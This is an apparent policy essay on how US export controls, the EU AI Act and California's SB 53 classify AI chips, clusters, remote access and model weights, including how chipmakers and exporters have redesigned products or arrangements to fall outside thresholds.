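The density formula also lets a designer avoid the rule by keeping silicon that the chip hardly uses. If Nvidia had put the H20's performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the rule would have covered the chip. Nvidia instead used the H100's larger die with most of the arithmetic units disabled, so the rule did not cover the H20.

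### From the A100 to the H20

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met the interconnect limit exactly. That limit made some sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 modified in the same way, followed in 2023. Both are redesigns, since Nvidia changed the product. The company made its motive clear by saying openly that the A800 met the government's test.

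It is less clear how far these chips defeated the rule's purpose. Slower links make large training runs harder, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. It reported reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication, so the limit made training less efficient, though good engineering kept the loss small.

BIS replaced the test a year after introducing it. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the old paragraph a, including the interconnect limit, and substituted the simpler paragraphs a and b. The new test covered the A800 and H800 because they had always done arithmetic as fast as the originals. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but said it had rewritten 3A090 partly to simplify the calculations.

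The 2023 revision also made relabelling harder. A chip or computer with encryption features, for example, might belong under information security on the export list rather than under 3A090. In 2022 BIS had covered such items with a catch-all phrase about any other listed item that met the same performance figures. In 2023 it added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine other entries to identify these items.

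Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) described the package as closing loopholes, and passed on press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year. Nvidia's next redesign took only weeks. It prepared three chips for China, each below a different part of the new thresholds:

- **H20:** a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400.
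- **L20:** a performance density of about 3.14, against a threshold of 3.2.
- **L2:** a TPP of about 1,544, against a threshold of 1,600, below which density doesn't matter.

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so as a training chip it complied with the spirit of the rule as well as the letter. But when a chip runs a finished model, it has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word or part of a word, and memory speed often limits how fast it can do this. The H20's memory delivers about 4 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.35 for the standard H100. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. Reading them all once takes 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and about 21 on an H100, so the H20 could be faster for a single user.

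Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory speed, and the 2023 thresholds no longer limited the speed of links between chips. The H20 has the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. Its arithmetic is therefore a case of redesign, but the chip remained useful because of something closer to an omission in the rules. BIS wrote the entry when training was the main concern, and running models for users became much more important afterwards.

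In April 2025 the government closed this gap without amending 3A090. It told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence for China, as did any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Three months later Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

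BIS put the new approach into writing in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second, a criterion BIS added. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and it requires the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

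A TPP of 2,400 can be enough to require a licence, but an exporter can still get one for a chip with a TPP of 20,000. Nvidia had gone to great trouble to stay below the 2,400 threshold, and by 2026 a more powerful chip could be sold to China with permission.

### The same silicon in a games card

One part of 3A090 does depend on how a company describes its chip. The entry excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is under 4,800. This exclusion is meant for gaming graphics cards.

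Whether the rule covers a card can depend on the market it is meant for, as two Nvidia cards show. Both use the same chip design, with an area of about 294 square millimetres. The L4, a data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6, so paragraph a covers it. The GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a games card, is higher on both measures, with a TPP of about 2,570 and a density of about 8.7, but the rule does not cover it.

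The RTX 4090, at the top of the range, has a TPP of about 5,285, which is too high for the exclusion. Nvidia responded with another redesign, the RTX 4090 D for China, which has fewer working processing blocks and a TPP of about 4,700. It qualified for the exclusion only because it was also a games card. A data-centre card with the same figures would have fallen under paragraph a because its density is over 7.

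"Designed" is probably harder to fake than "marketed", because data-centre cards usually have more memory, a different cooling system and a shape that fits a server. Nvidia also separates the two markets through the licence for its GeForce drivers, the programs that let a computer use the card. Since 2017 that licence has barred most use in data centres. A customer who ignores it has what is in practice a data-centre machine, built from chips that 3A090 doesn't cover. IBM also used the licence for its Licensed Internal Code to set limits on a machine, though it did so to protect its own prices.

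BIS has become less willing to accept a designer's description of a chip. In 2024 researchers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found silicon made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, apparently to another company's order. A manufacturer often knows only what its customer reveals about a chip's final performance. In a rule published on 16 January 2025, BIS added a note to paragraph a requiring manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under that paragraph and is for data centres (Federal Register, 2025). They can overcome this presumption in a few ways, such as by having a trusted packaging company confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Less than a month later, BIS corrected the entry's licence requirement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

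A transistor count is a poor measure of AI performance, but it is hard to disguise from the company that assembles the chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

### When firmware sets the speed

A finished chip's speed depends on more than its silicon. Manufacturers routinely switch off parts of a chip, often because those parts have defects. The full H100 design, for instance, has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells the fastest version with 132 of them switched on. Factories usually switch parts off by breaking fuses, which are tiny connections that can't be repaired. Firmware can also limit a chip by capping its clock speed or leaving some of its circuits unused.

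If hardware is what is hard to change, a fuse counts as hardware, as the etched copper in an old IBM control store did, but a firmware limit that can be lifted does not. The wording of 3A090 once reflected this difference. The 2022 entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the specified link speed, so a limit that the owner could lift would not have exempted a chip. This is why Nvidia stressed that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

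That phrase disappeared in 2023 along with the interconnect test. The technical notes to the present entry require the highest speed theoretically possible, but they assume this is the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure. For most chips the two are the same. But if an H100's firmware held it to the speed of an H20, and its brochure gave only the lower speed, the chip would fall outside the rule by the brochure figure and inside it by the theoretical maximum. The theoretical maximum would also put it outside if the firmware counted as part of the chip, which is the same question that arose earlier about microcode.

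A sensible test of a firmware limit is whether the buyer could restore the speed, and few limits deserve much trust on that test. In 2021 Nvidia tried to make its RTX 3060 unattractive to miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum by roughly halving its mining speed. The driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked one another to enforce the limit. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed it on some cards, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash offered software that restored full speed on most of the cards Nvidia had restricted. A government or a large AI company would have far more reason to remove a limit than miners seeking modest profits.

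The January 2026 licensing policy requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test chips before they are shipped to China. Testing would expose false published specifications, but it would not reveal whether someone could remove a firmware limit after delivery unless the laboratory also tried to defeat that limit.

### Checks on where a chip is

Members of Congress have proposed using the same layers to track chips after export. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses in May 2025, would require covered chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that can verify their location. As introduced, the bill allowed the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical device. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it.

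Most proposals for verifying location rely on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server, say in Singapore, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and stops the clock.
4. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

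Beijing is more than 4,400 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing could not reply to Singapore in less than about 44 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Without the signature, though, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer in the chip's place.

Such a check uses a key in the hardware, firmware that produces the signature, and a program on a distant server that does the timing. The bill accepts a mechanism at any of these layers, so it doesn't have to settle whether the mechanism is hardware or software, and companies can use chips that already have suitable keys. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software for its customers, which suggests that some chips would not need new circuits.

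The disadvantage is that some layers are easier to remove than others. A server's owner controls its software and can delete a program that reports the server's location. A missing report might alert the exporter, but the chip would keep working. A firmware check that shut the chip down unless it regularly received permission to run would be much stronger. It would also give the manufacturer, or anyone who stole the manufacturer's keys, a way to disable other people's computers.

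### Renting a chip in another country

A company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one over the internet. For years the export rules did not cover this. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. It had long held, similarly, that a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, provided the customer received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

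This gap began as something close to an omission. In 2009 nobody was renting thousands of AI chips at a time, and BIS was answering a question about an ordinary business service. After 2022 the gap became a way around the controls. A Chinese company could train the same model on the same H100s as long as the chips were in, say, Malaysia. Only the transaction had changed, not the chip or its name, which fits Victor Fleischer's description of regulatory arbitrage.

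The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a licence to ship covered chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. But the requirement applied to shipments, and a Chinese company that rented chips from a Malaysian or American owner was not shipped any.

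The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* changed this on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes public comments until January. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

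The rule still applies to the chips. Exporting, re-exporting or transferring them now requires a licence if the party doing so knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review applications case by case.

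Computing power counts as significant above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s or 2,400 A100s. Exporters calculate the aggregate by adding up the TPP of every chip, as they already did on licence applications, according to a copy of the regulations that the trade website CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million, so a Chinese company's rental of a cluster that size abroad would require a licence.

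The new control covers only items under 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" paragraphs, so an older gap remains. The H20's specifications put it outside 3A090, so a data centre full of H20s would seem to add nothing to the total.

The rule can also apply after the chips have arrived. A data centre owner that bought them for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change of use. Owners already doing so have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

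The Department of Commerce exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But a recommender can run on the same chips as any other large model, so the exemption depends entirely on what the customer is doing with them. It is probably the easiest part of the new rule to exploit by relabelling other work as a recommender. The owner of a data centre may see only how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and would have to rely largely on the customer's description of the work.

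The rule also seems to leave out data centres inside the United States. Its restrictions apply to exports, re-exports and transfers involving data centres overseas, and an American company that buys chips at home and rents remote access to them to a Chinese customer hasn't exported anything in the usual sense. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the export-control statute. BIS could then regulate that access without having to tie a licence to a shipment or transfer of chips.

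Following an executive order, the November rule replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI" throughout. The change does not affect which chips the rule covers, because 3A090 depends on TPP and density.

### What counts as one cluster

A rule about clusters has to define where one computer system ends and another begins. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI attempted this for a different purpose. It would have required companies to report very large computing clusters to the government, along with models trained using more than a certain amount of computing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so its definition has no legal force, but it is still useful to test.

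A set of machines was a computing cluster under the order if it met three conditions:

- The machines were physically together in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through one another.
- Their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10²⁰ operations per second.

The last condition is inexact because it doesn't specify the kind of operation. An H100 has three plausible peak speeds, and the number of chips in a covered cluster depends on which one applies.

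| Kind of operation | Peak speed of one H100 (operations per second) | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | About 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | About 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10¹⁵ | About 25,300 |

The wording "theoretical maximum" favours the last row, though few developers train models that way. Later chips can work on 4-bit numbers, which would lower the count again without making the chips any better at 16-bit work. TPP largely avoids this problem by multiplying speed by bit length. In September 2024 BIS proposed a reporting rule that excluded sparsity and raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second, but never put the rule into effect.

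The single-data-centre condition caused a more basic problem. Suppose a company trains one model on 60,000 H100s, split equally among three cities. Together the chips can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, which is above the threshold, but each site reaches only 0.4 × 10²⁰. On that measure the company has no covered cluster, although it could train much the same model as a competitor with all its chips in one place.

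The drafters had a technical reason to focus on single sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different examples and then combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Sending it between cities at 100 gigabits per second takes 16 seconds. If the calculations for each step take 10 seconds, the chips spend more time waiting than calculating.

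But the groups don't have to combine their work after every step. In November 2023, a few weeks after the order, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which each group trains separately for about 500 steps before sharing its results. In the example above, the groups would then wait 16 seconds in every 5,000, or about 0.3% of the time. The experiments used small models, and sharing less often can make training less effective, so they did not prove that a company could train a leading model this way.

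In December 2023 Google announced that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres, using its own fast network to synchronise the chips. There were probably far too few chips to reach 10²⁰ operations per second even at a single site, so spreading them out did not take them outside the order's definition. Google also had practical reasons to use several sites, since it is hard to find enough space and electricity in one place. Such training is an omission from the definition. Dividing a planned cluster in two to avoid reporting it would be redesign, but an outsider could not tell which had happened by looking at the buildings.

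The November 2026 rule on remote access instead counts computing power at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of two sites in different countries. Each site provides about 11 million TPP, just below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 22 million and the chips need a licence.

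An operator can still avoid the threshold by keeping its sites separate, and the law firm is already advising companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. If the customer can't combine the two sites, separating them does what BIS wanted. But the customer might combine them itself with a method like DiLoCo, sending results from one site to the other every hour or so over an ordinary connection. It is unclear whether the two sites would then count as one, since the operator would not have linked them.

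## Model weights: software, technology or part of a machine

Unlike the chips that run it, a model's weights can leave a data centre as a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in under half an hour. A government that wants to control such files has to decide whether they are goods, programs or information, because export law treats each differently.

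### Commodities, software and technology

The US export regulations sort items into three categories. Software is a collection of programs or microprograms, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or convert into a form it can execute. The software definition includes microprograms, so it covers microcode in the strict sense. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint, a formula or a manual. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology.

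An entry's number on the control list shows its category. In 3A090, the entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Entries beginning 4D cover computer software, and those beginning 4E cover computer technology.

If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, the regulations treat that as an export to the engineer's country. This rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. A company might therefore need a licence to give a foreign employee in California access to its weights if they are classed as technology, but not if they are classed as executable software.

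BIS has not always kept to the ordinary meaning of these categories. Encryption programs are software, but BIS treats them as commodities for licensing purposes. According to a note on the control list, it controls them for their "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value".

### The entry for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091, which classified model weights as technology. The rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*.

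That was a slightly odd choice, because in the same document BIS described AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations". BIS may have thought of the code as the program and the weights as information needed to use it.

The entry covered "parameters", which BIS defined as any value learned during training. It applied if training the model, including any later fine-tuning, had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS's worked example comes to six operations per weight for each token of training data, which in a language model is a word or part of a word. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

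BIS used training compute as a stand-in for how capable a model is, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers.

An exporter would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed denial of applications for all destinations except the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based in those places could have stored weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards.

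The rule also covered some weights made abroad. It used a type of provision designed for factories, in effect treating a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. The provision applied to weights produced by a "complete plant" outside the United States or by a "major component" of such a plant, and BIS counted controlled chips and servers as major components.

### The exemption for published weights

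Entry 4E091 did not cover weights that their developer had published. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The exemption also covered models made from published weights with limited further training.

A closed model also fell outside the entry if its developer had used less training compute than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, since an adversary could download something at least as good. BIS specified that the figure should not fall as training methods improved, so the effective threshold could only rise.

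This reasoning works for a model weaker than those already public, but the exemption for published weights had no upper limit. A company that trained a model with 10²⁷ operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them online. BIS promised to monitor open models and reconsider the exemption if the risks grew.

### What happened after May 2025

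On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Steptoe, BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster reported that the interim final rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access to chips formally removed the entry, along with most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

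The November rule doesn't appear to replace the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule covers access to chips and servers but doesn't mention weights. Under the Bureau's classification procedure, an item that no entry describes is "EAR99", which usually needs a licence only for embargoed countries and for certain recipients and uses. As of December 2026, unpublished weights seem to be EAR99, however much compute was used to train them.

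The government did restrict two models between these dates. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. It could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers.

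Officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). A former government lawyer discussed the order's legal basis in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), which called the controls "unprecedented". *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns.

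Anthropic's ordinary customers send text to its servers and get text back, but never receive the model weights. BIS's older guidance on cloud computing did not treat such use as an export. The AI Diffusion Rule likewise placed no new limits on using a model through an interface, so that foreign customers could benefit while the weights stayed somewhere secure. The June order, by contrast, stopped people from using the models even though no file had moved.

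One of BIS's reasons for guarding weights was that whoever holds them can more easily remove a model's safeguards. This reason for treating the file and the service differently is weaker if users can get round the safeguards through the interface. The difference still matters, because Anthropic could shut down a service almost at once, while nobody can recall a copied file.

### Instructions or numbers?

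The argument for treating weights as software is that they determine what a model does. Two models can run on identical code, with one translating Portuguese and the other writing computer programs, because their weights differ. On this view, the code that multiplies the numbers is more like a processor, and the weights are loaded to make it do a particular job. Microcode is similar. The words in a control store are only patterns of bits until fixed circuits read them, but people generally accept that a microprogram is a program.

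The argument for treating weights as data is that the file contains numbers and no instructions. For a unit with two inputs, the processor performs two multiplications and one addition in the same order whether the weights are 2 and −1 or 0.5 and 3. A word of microcode, by contrast, determines which gates open and which word comes next. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) makes a similar distinction by dividing AI into seven components and listing weights, which "encode knowledge", separately from source code, which "defines structure".

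Model weights are less distinct from ordinary programs than they seem. Many large models are divided into parts called experts, and some of the weights determine which experts process each piece of text, so those weights influence what the computer does next. Ordinary programs are also data to whatever runs them. A BASIC program, for example, is text to the interpreter that carries it out. Showing that weights are data therefore doesn't show that they aren't also a program.

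Under the American export definition, though, the argument that weights are data is probably stronger, because software has to be a sequence of instructions. A model's code fits that description but its weights don't, even if neither is useful alone. The copyright test from *Allen-Myland*, whether the author could have written the code differently, is no easier to apply to weights, because nobody wrote them.

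Weights meet the literal definition of "technology" in the regulations if they are information someone needs to use a program. But nobody learns how to do anything by reading a trillion weights, as an engineer can by reading a blueprint or a manual. BIS would have done better to follow its treatment of encryption, since weights are controlled because of what a computer can do with them.

The choice could also matter in a free-speech case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. If a developer sued over an export licence, the government would want to argue, as it does for encryption, that it was controlling a function. Classifying weights as technology emphasises that they are information, which the developer would want to argue.

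### Models and systems in Europe, foundation models in California

The European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, distinguishes models from systems, and the distinction doesn't depend on whether a model is software. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. Under the Act's explanatory text, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

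A chatbot is therefore a system with a model inside it, and each has its own rules. The model's provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. The duties for a system depend mostly on its use, and are much stricter for screening job applicants than for suggesting recipes. A company that makes both can't avoid the model rules by selling only the finished chatbot, because the Act treats the model inside as being on the market too.

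The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its capability, but a provider's duties depend on whether it places the model on the market. The Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before then, so it mainly regulates products.

The Act also exempts open models, though more narrowly than the AI Diffusion Rule does. A provider can skip most of the documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the architecture and use. This makes some sense, since outsiders can then examine the model themselves. The exemption does not apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Nobel and colleagues object that the Act relaxes its requirements for open models without demanding openness about their training datasets. The objection is fair as regards the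 datasets themselves, although open providers still have to publish the summary of their training content.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train is a "frontier model", and most of the law's duties concern frontier models.

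California's definition of a foundation model is worded much like the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, but it depends on what the developer designed the model to do rather than on what the model can do. A huge model that was designed to be general-purpose but lacks general capabilities could therefore meet California's definition and not the EU's. California also has no separate category for AI systems. Its definition of an AI model begins with an "engineered or machine-based system", which is roughly how the EU defines an AI system.

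SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and it has no exemption for open weights. But its duties fall on the company that trained the model, regardless of where the weights are stored or whether the model is for sale, though some duties begin only when the company releases the model. Of the three rules, it comes closest to regulating capability, again using training compute as a proxy.

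### Compressed, subtracted and divided weights

These definitions give the same result for an ordinary file of weights from a large new model, but different results for unusual forms. The table shows the likely results for a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, if its own developer supplies it to customers in each form. It treats 4E091 as if it were still in force.

| Form of the model | Covered by 4E091? | Covered by the EU AI Act? | Covered by SB 53? |
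|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to lower precision | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A file of differences from a public model | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| Weights divided among several holders | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Access through an interface only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weights built into a chip | Unclear | Probably | Yes |

**Quantization** compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to about 35. Four bits allow only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. If the values are 0.05 apart, for example, 0.137 becomes 0.15. The model usually behaves much as before, but almost none of the numbers in the new file are the ones training produced.

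Entry 4E091 covered values "learned during training", so an exporter reading it literally could have claimed that it didn't cover rounded values. BIS added a note that foreign-made weights stayed covered after fine-tuning or quantization, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA, a public archive of AI policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The general definition had no such note, which gave exporters of American weights a further argument, though a weak one, because a rounded copy of the weights still contains what the model learned.

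A **difference file** holds the result of subtracting one model's weights from another's. In 2023 the research group LMSYS released its chatbot Vicuna this way because Vicuna was a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, and Meta's licence did not let LMSYS distribute LLaMA's own weights. Anyone who already had those weights could add the differences to get Vicuna.

A company could get around an export rule in the same way. Suppose it trains a closed model from scratch, with the same number and arrangement of weights as a public model. If a particular weight is 0.82 in the closed model and 0.35 in the public one, the company sends the difference, 0.47. The recipient downloads the public model and adds its 0.35 to get 0.82. Repeating this for every weight recovers the closed model exactly, though training produced none of the numbers in the file the company sent.

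Under export law, sending technology in a securely encrypted file is generally not an export, because nobody can read the file without the key. That rule doesn't help the exporter much here, because the "key" to the subtracted weights is a public model that anyone can download. BIS would surely have called this evasion, and the EU Act's definition applies regardless of how a provider supplies the model. The wording of 4E091 still left room for an argument, which BIS could have ruled out by also mentioning files "from which a person can readily obtain" the weights.

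**Dividing the weights** is possible because a model works in layers, each passing its results to the next. One company could hold layers 1 to 40 and another layers 41 to 80, and they could send the intermediate results between them, though neither would have a working model. This would not have avoided 4E091, which covered parameters for a large enough model and set no minimum number of them. Read literally, it covered even a single weight, which is too broad but avoids the splitting problem that clusters raise.

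The EU Act applies less clearly here, since half a model doesn't perform a wide range of tasks. A company that organised the arrangement and sold the result would probably be the provider of the whole model, but without such a company it is hard to say who the provider would be.

SB 53 covers every form in the table because the developer trained the model, and nothing it does to the file afterwards changes that. The law is therefore difficult to escape by relabelling or redesign, but it does little about anyone other than the developer. If a thief copied the weights and sent them abroad, the export entry would have applied to the thief as much as to the developer, because it covered the file regardless of who held it. SB 53 might require the developer to report the theft, but it puts no duties on someone who merely holds a copy.

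### A model wired into a chip

In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced the HC1, a chip with the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model built into its circuits instead of stored in memory. The chip can therefore run only that model. Taalas said the HC1 produced about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a single user, far faster than general-purpose chips running the same model.

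The customer can still adjust the model a little, because the HC1 has some ordinary memory for an adapter, a compact difference file. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter might hold two tables of 4,096 by 8, whose product the chip adds to the original. The adapter then holds 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

Taalas has wired a language model's weights into a chip, just as floating-point addition moved from software into circuits decades earlier. These weights are hardware by the four everyday tests. They are physical, nobody can change them without making a new chip, the chip can't work without them, and the maker supplies them.

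Whether the chip rule, 3A090, covers the HC1 depends on the chip's peak speed and the bit width of its operations. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights and needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 17,000 tokens per second is about 272 trillion operations per second. If those operations use 8-bit numbers, the chip's TPP is about 2,180. Its die is about 815 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.7, and the chip falls just outside the rule. With 16-bit numbers, both figures double and the rule covers it. The rule counts the theoretical peak, which may well be higher than the speed one user sees, so only Taalas could settle the question.

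Entry 4E091 would not have covered the weights, because Meta had published them. The model was also too small to be covered. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The exemption for published weights does no harm here, since anyone could download the same model.

A powerful closed model would be a more serious test. Suppose a company wires a model with 500 billion weights into about 60 chips of the HC1's size, and designs them to produce only ten tokens per second. The whole set would need to perform 10 trillion operations per second, a TPP of about 80 with 8-bit numbers. 3A090 applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so none of these would come close. The cumulative threshold in the November 2026 rule wouldn't cover them either, because it leaves such chips out of the total.

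If 4E091 were still in force, the company could argue that it was exporting a commodity and that the buyer received no technology. Under the export regulations, however, inspecting an object can release technology if the inspection reveals it, so the argument would depend on whether the buyer could read the weights out of the silicon, perhaps by stripping the chip layer by layer under an electron microscope. That would be extremely laborious on a chip with billions of tiny features, but a government might think it worthwhile.

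The EU Act is better suited to a model built into a chip. Its explanatory text lists a "physical copy" among the ways of placing a model on the market, along with downloads and interfaces. The drafters were probably thinking of a disk, but the phrase also fits a chip. SB 53 would still cover the developer.

It is less obvious that the chip should be treated like a file. BIS worried that anyone who obtained weights could copy them endlessly, remove the safeguards and use the model permanently. A buyer of the 60 chips also gets permanent use of the model, but can't make a 61st chip without a semiconductor factory. Removing the safeguards would be harder too, unless the chips accept adapters. A sensible control might therefore be looser than one on weights and tighter than one on slow chips. In December 2026 neither the chip entry nor any entry for weights would require a licence to export the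 60 chips to most countries.

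## Modified models and the counting of training compute

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both use training compute to identify the most powerful models, as the unenforced American export entry for weights did. The total is easy to define if one company trains a model once and never changes it, but few models have such a simple history. Developers keep training their models after release, and other firms fine-tune them. Some people merge models, usually by averaging their weights. Others use distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Lawmakers then have to decide whose operations count toward the total, and whether the changed model is a new one for which a different company is responsible.

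### Where the thresholds stand

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | 10²³ | Produces text, speech, or images or video from text | Published July 2025, not binding |
| EU AI Act: model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ | None, but the provider can contest the result | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 |
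| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Computing cost over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

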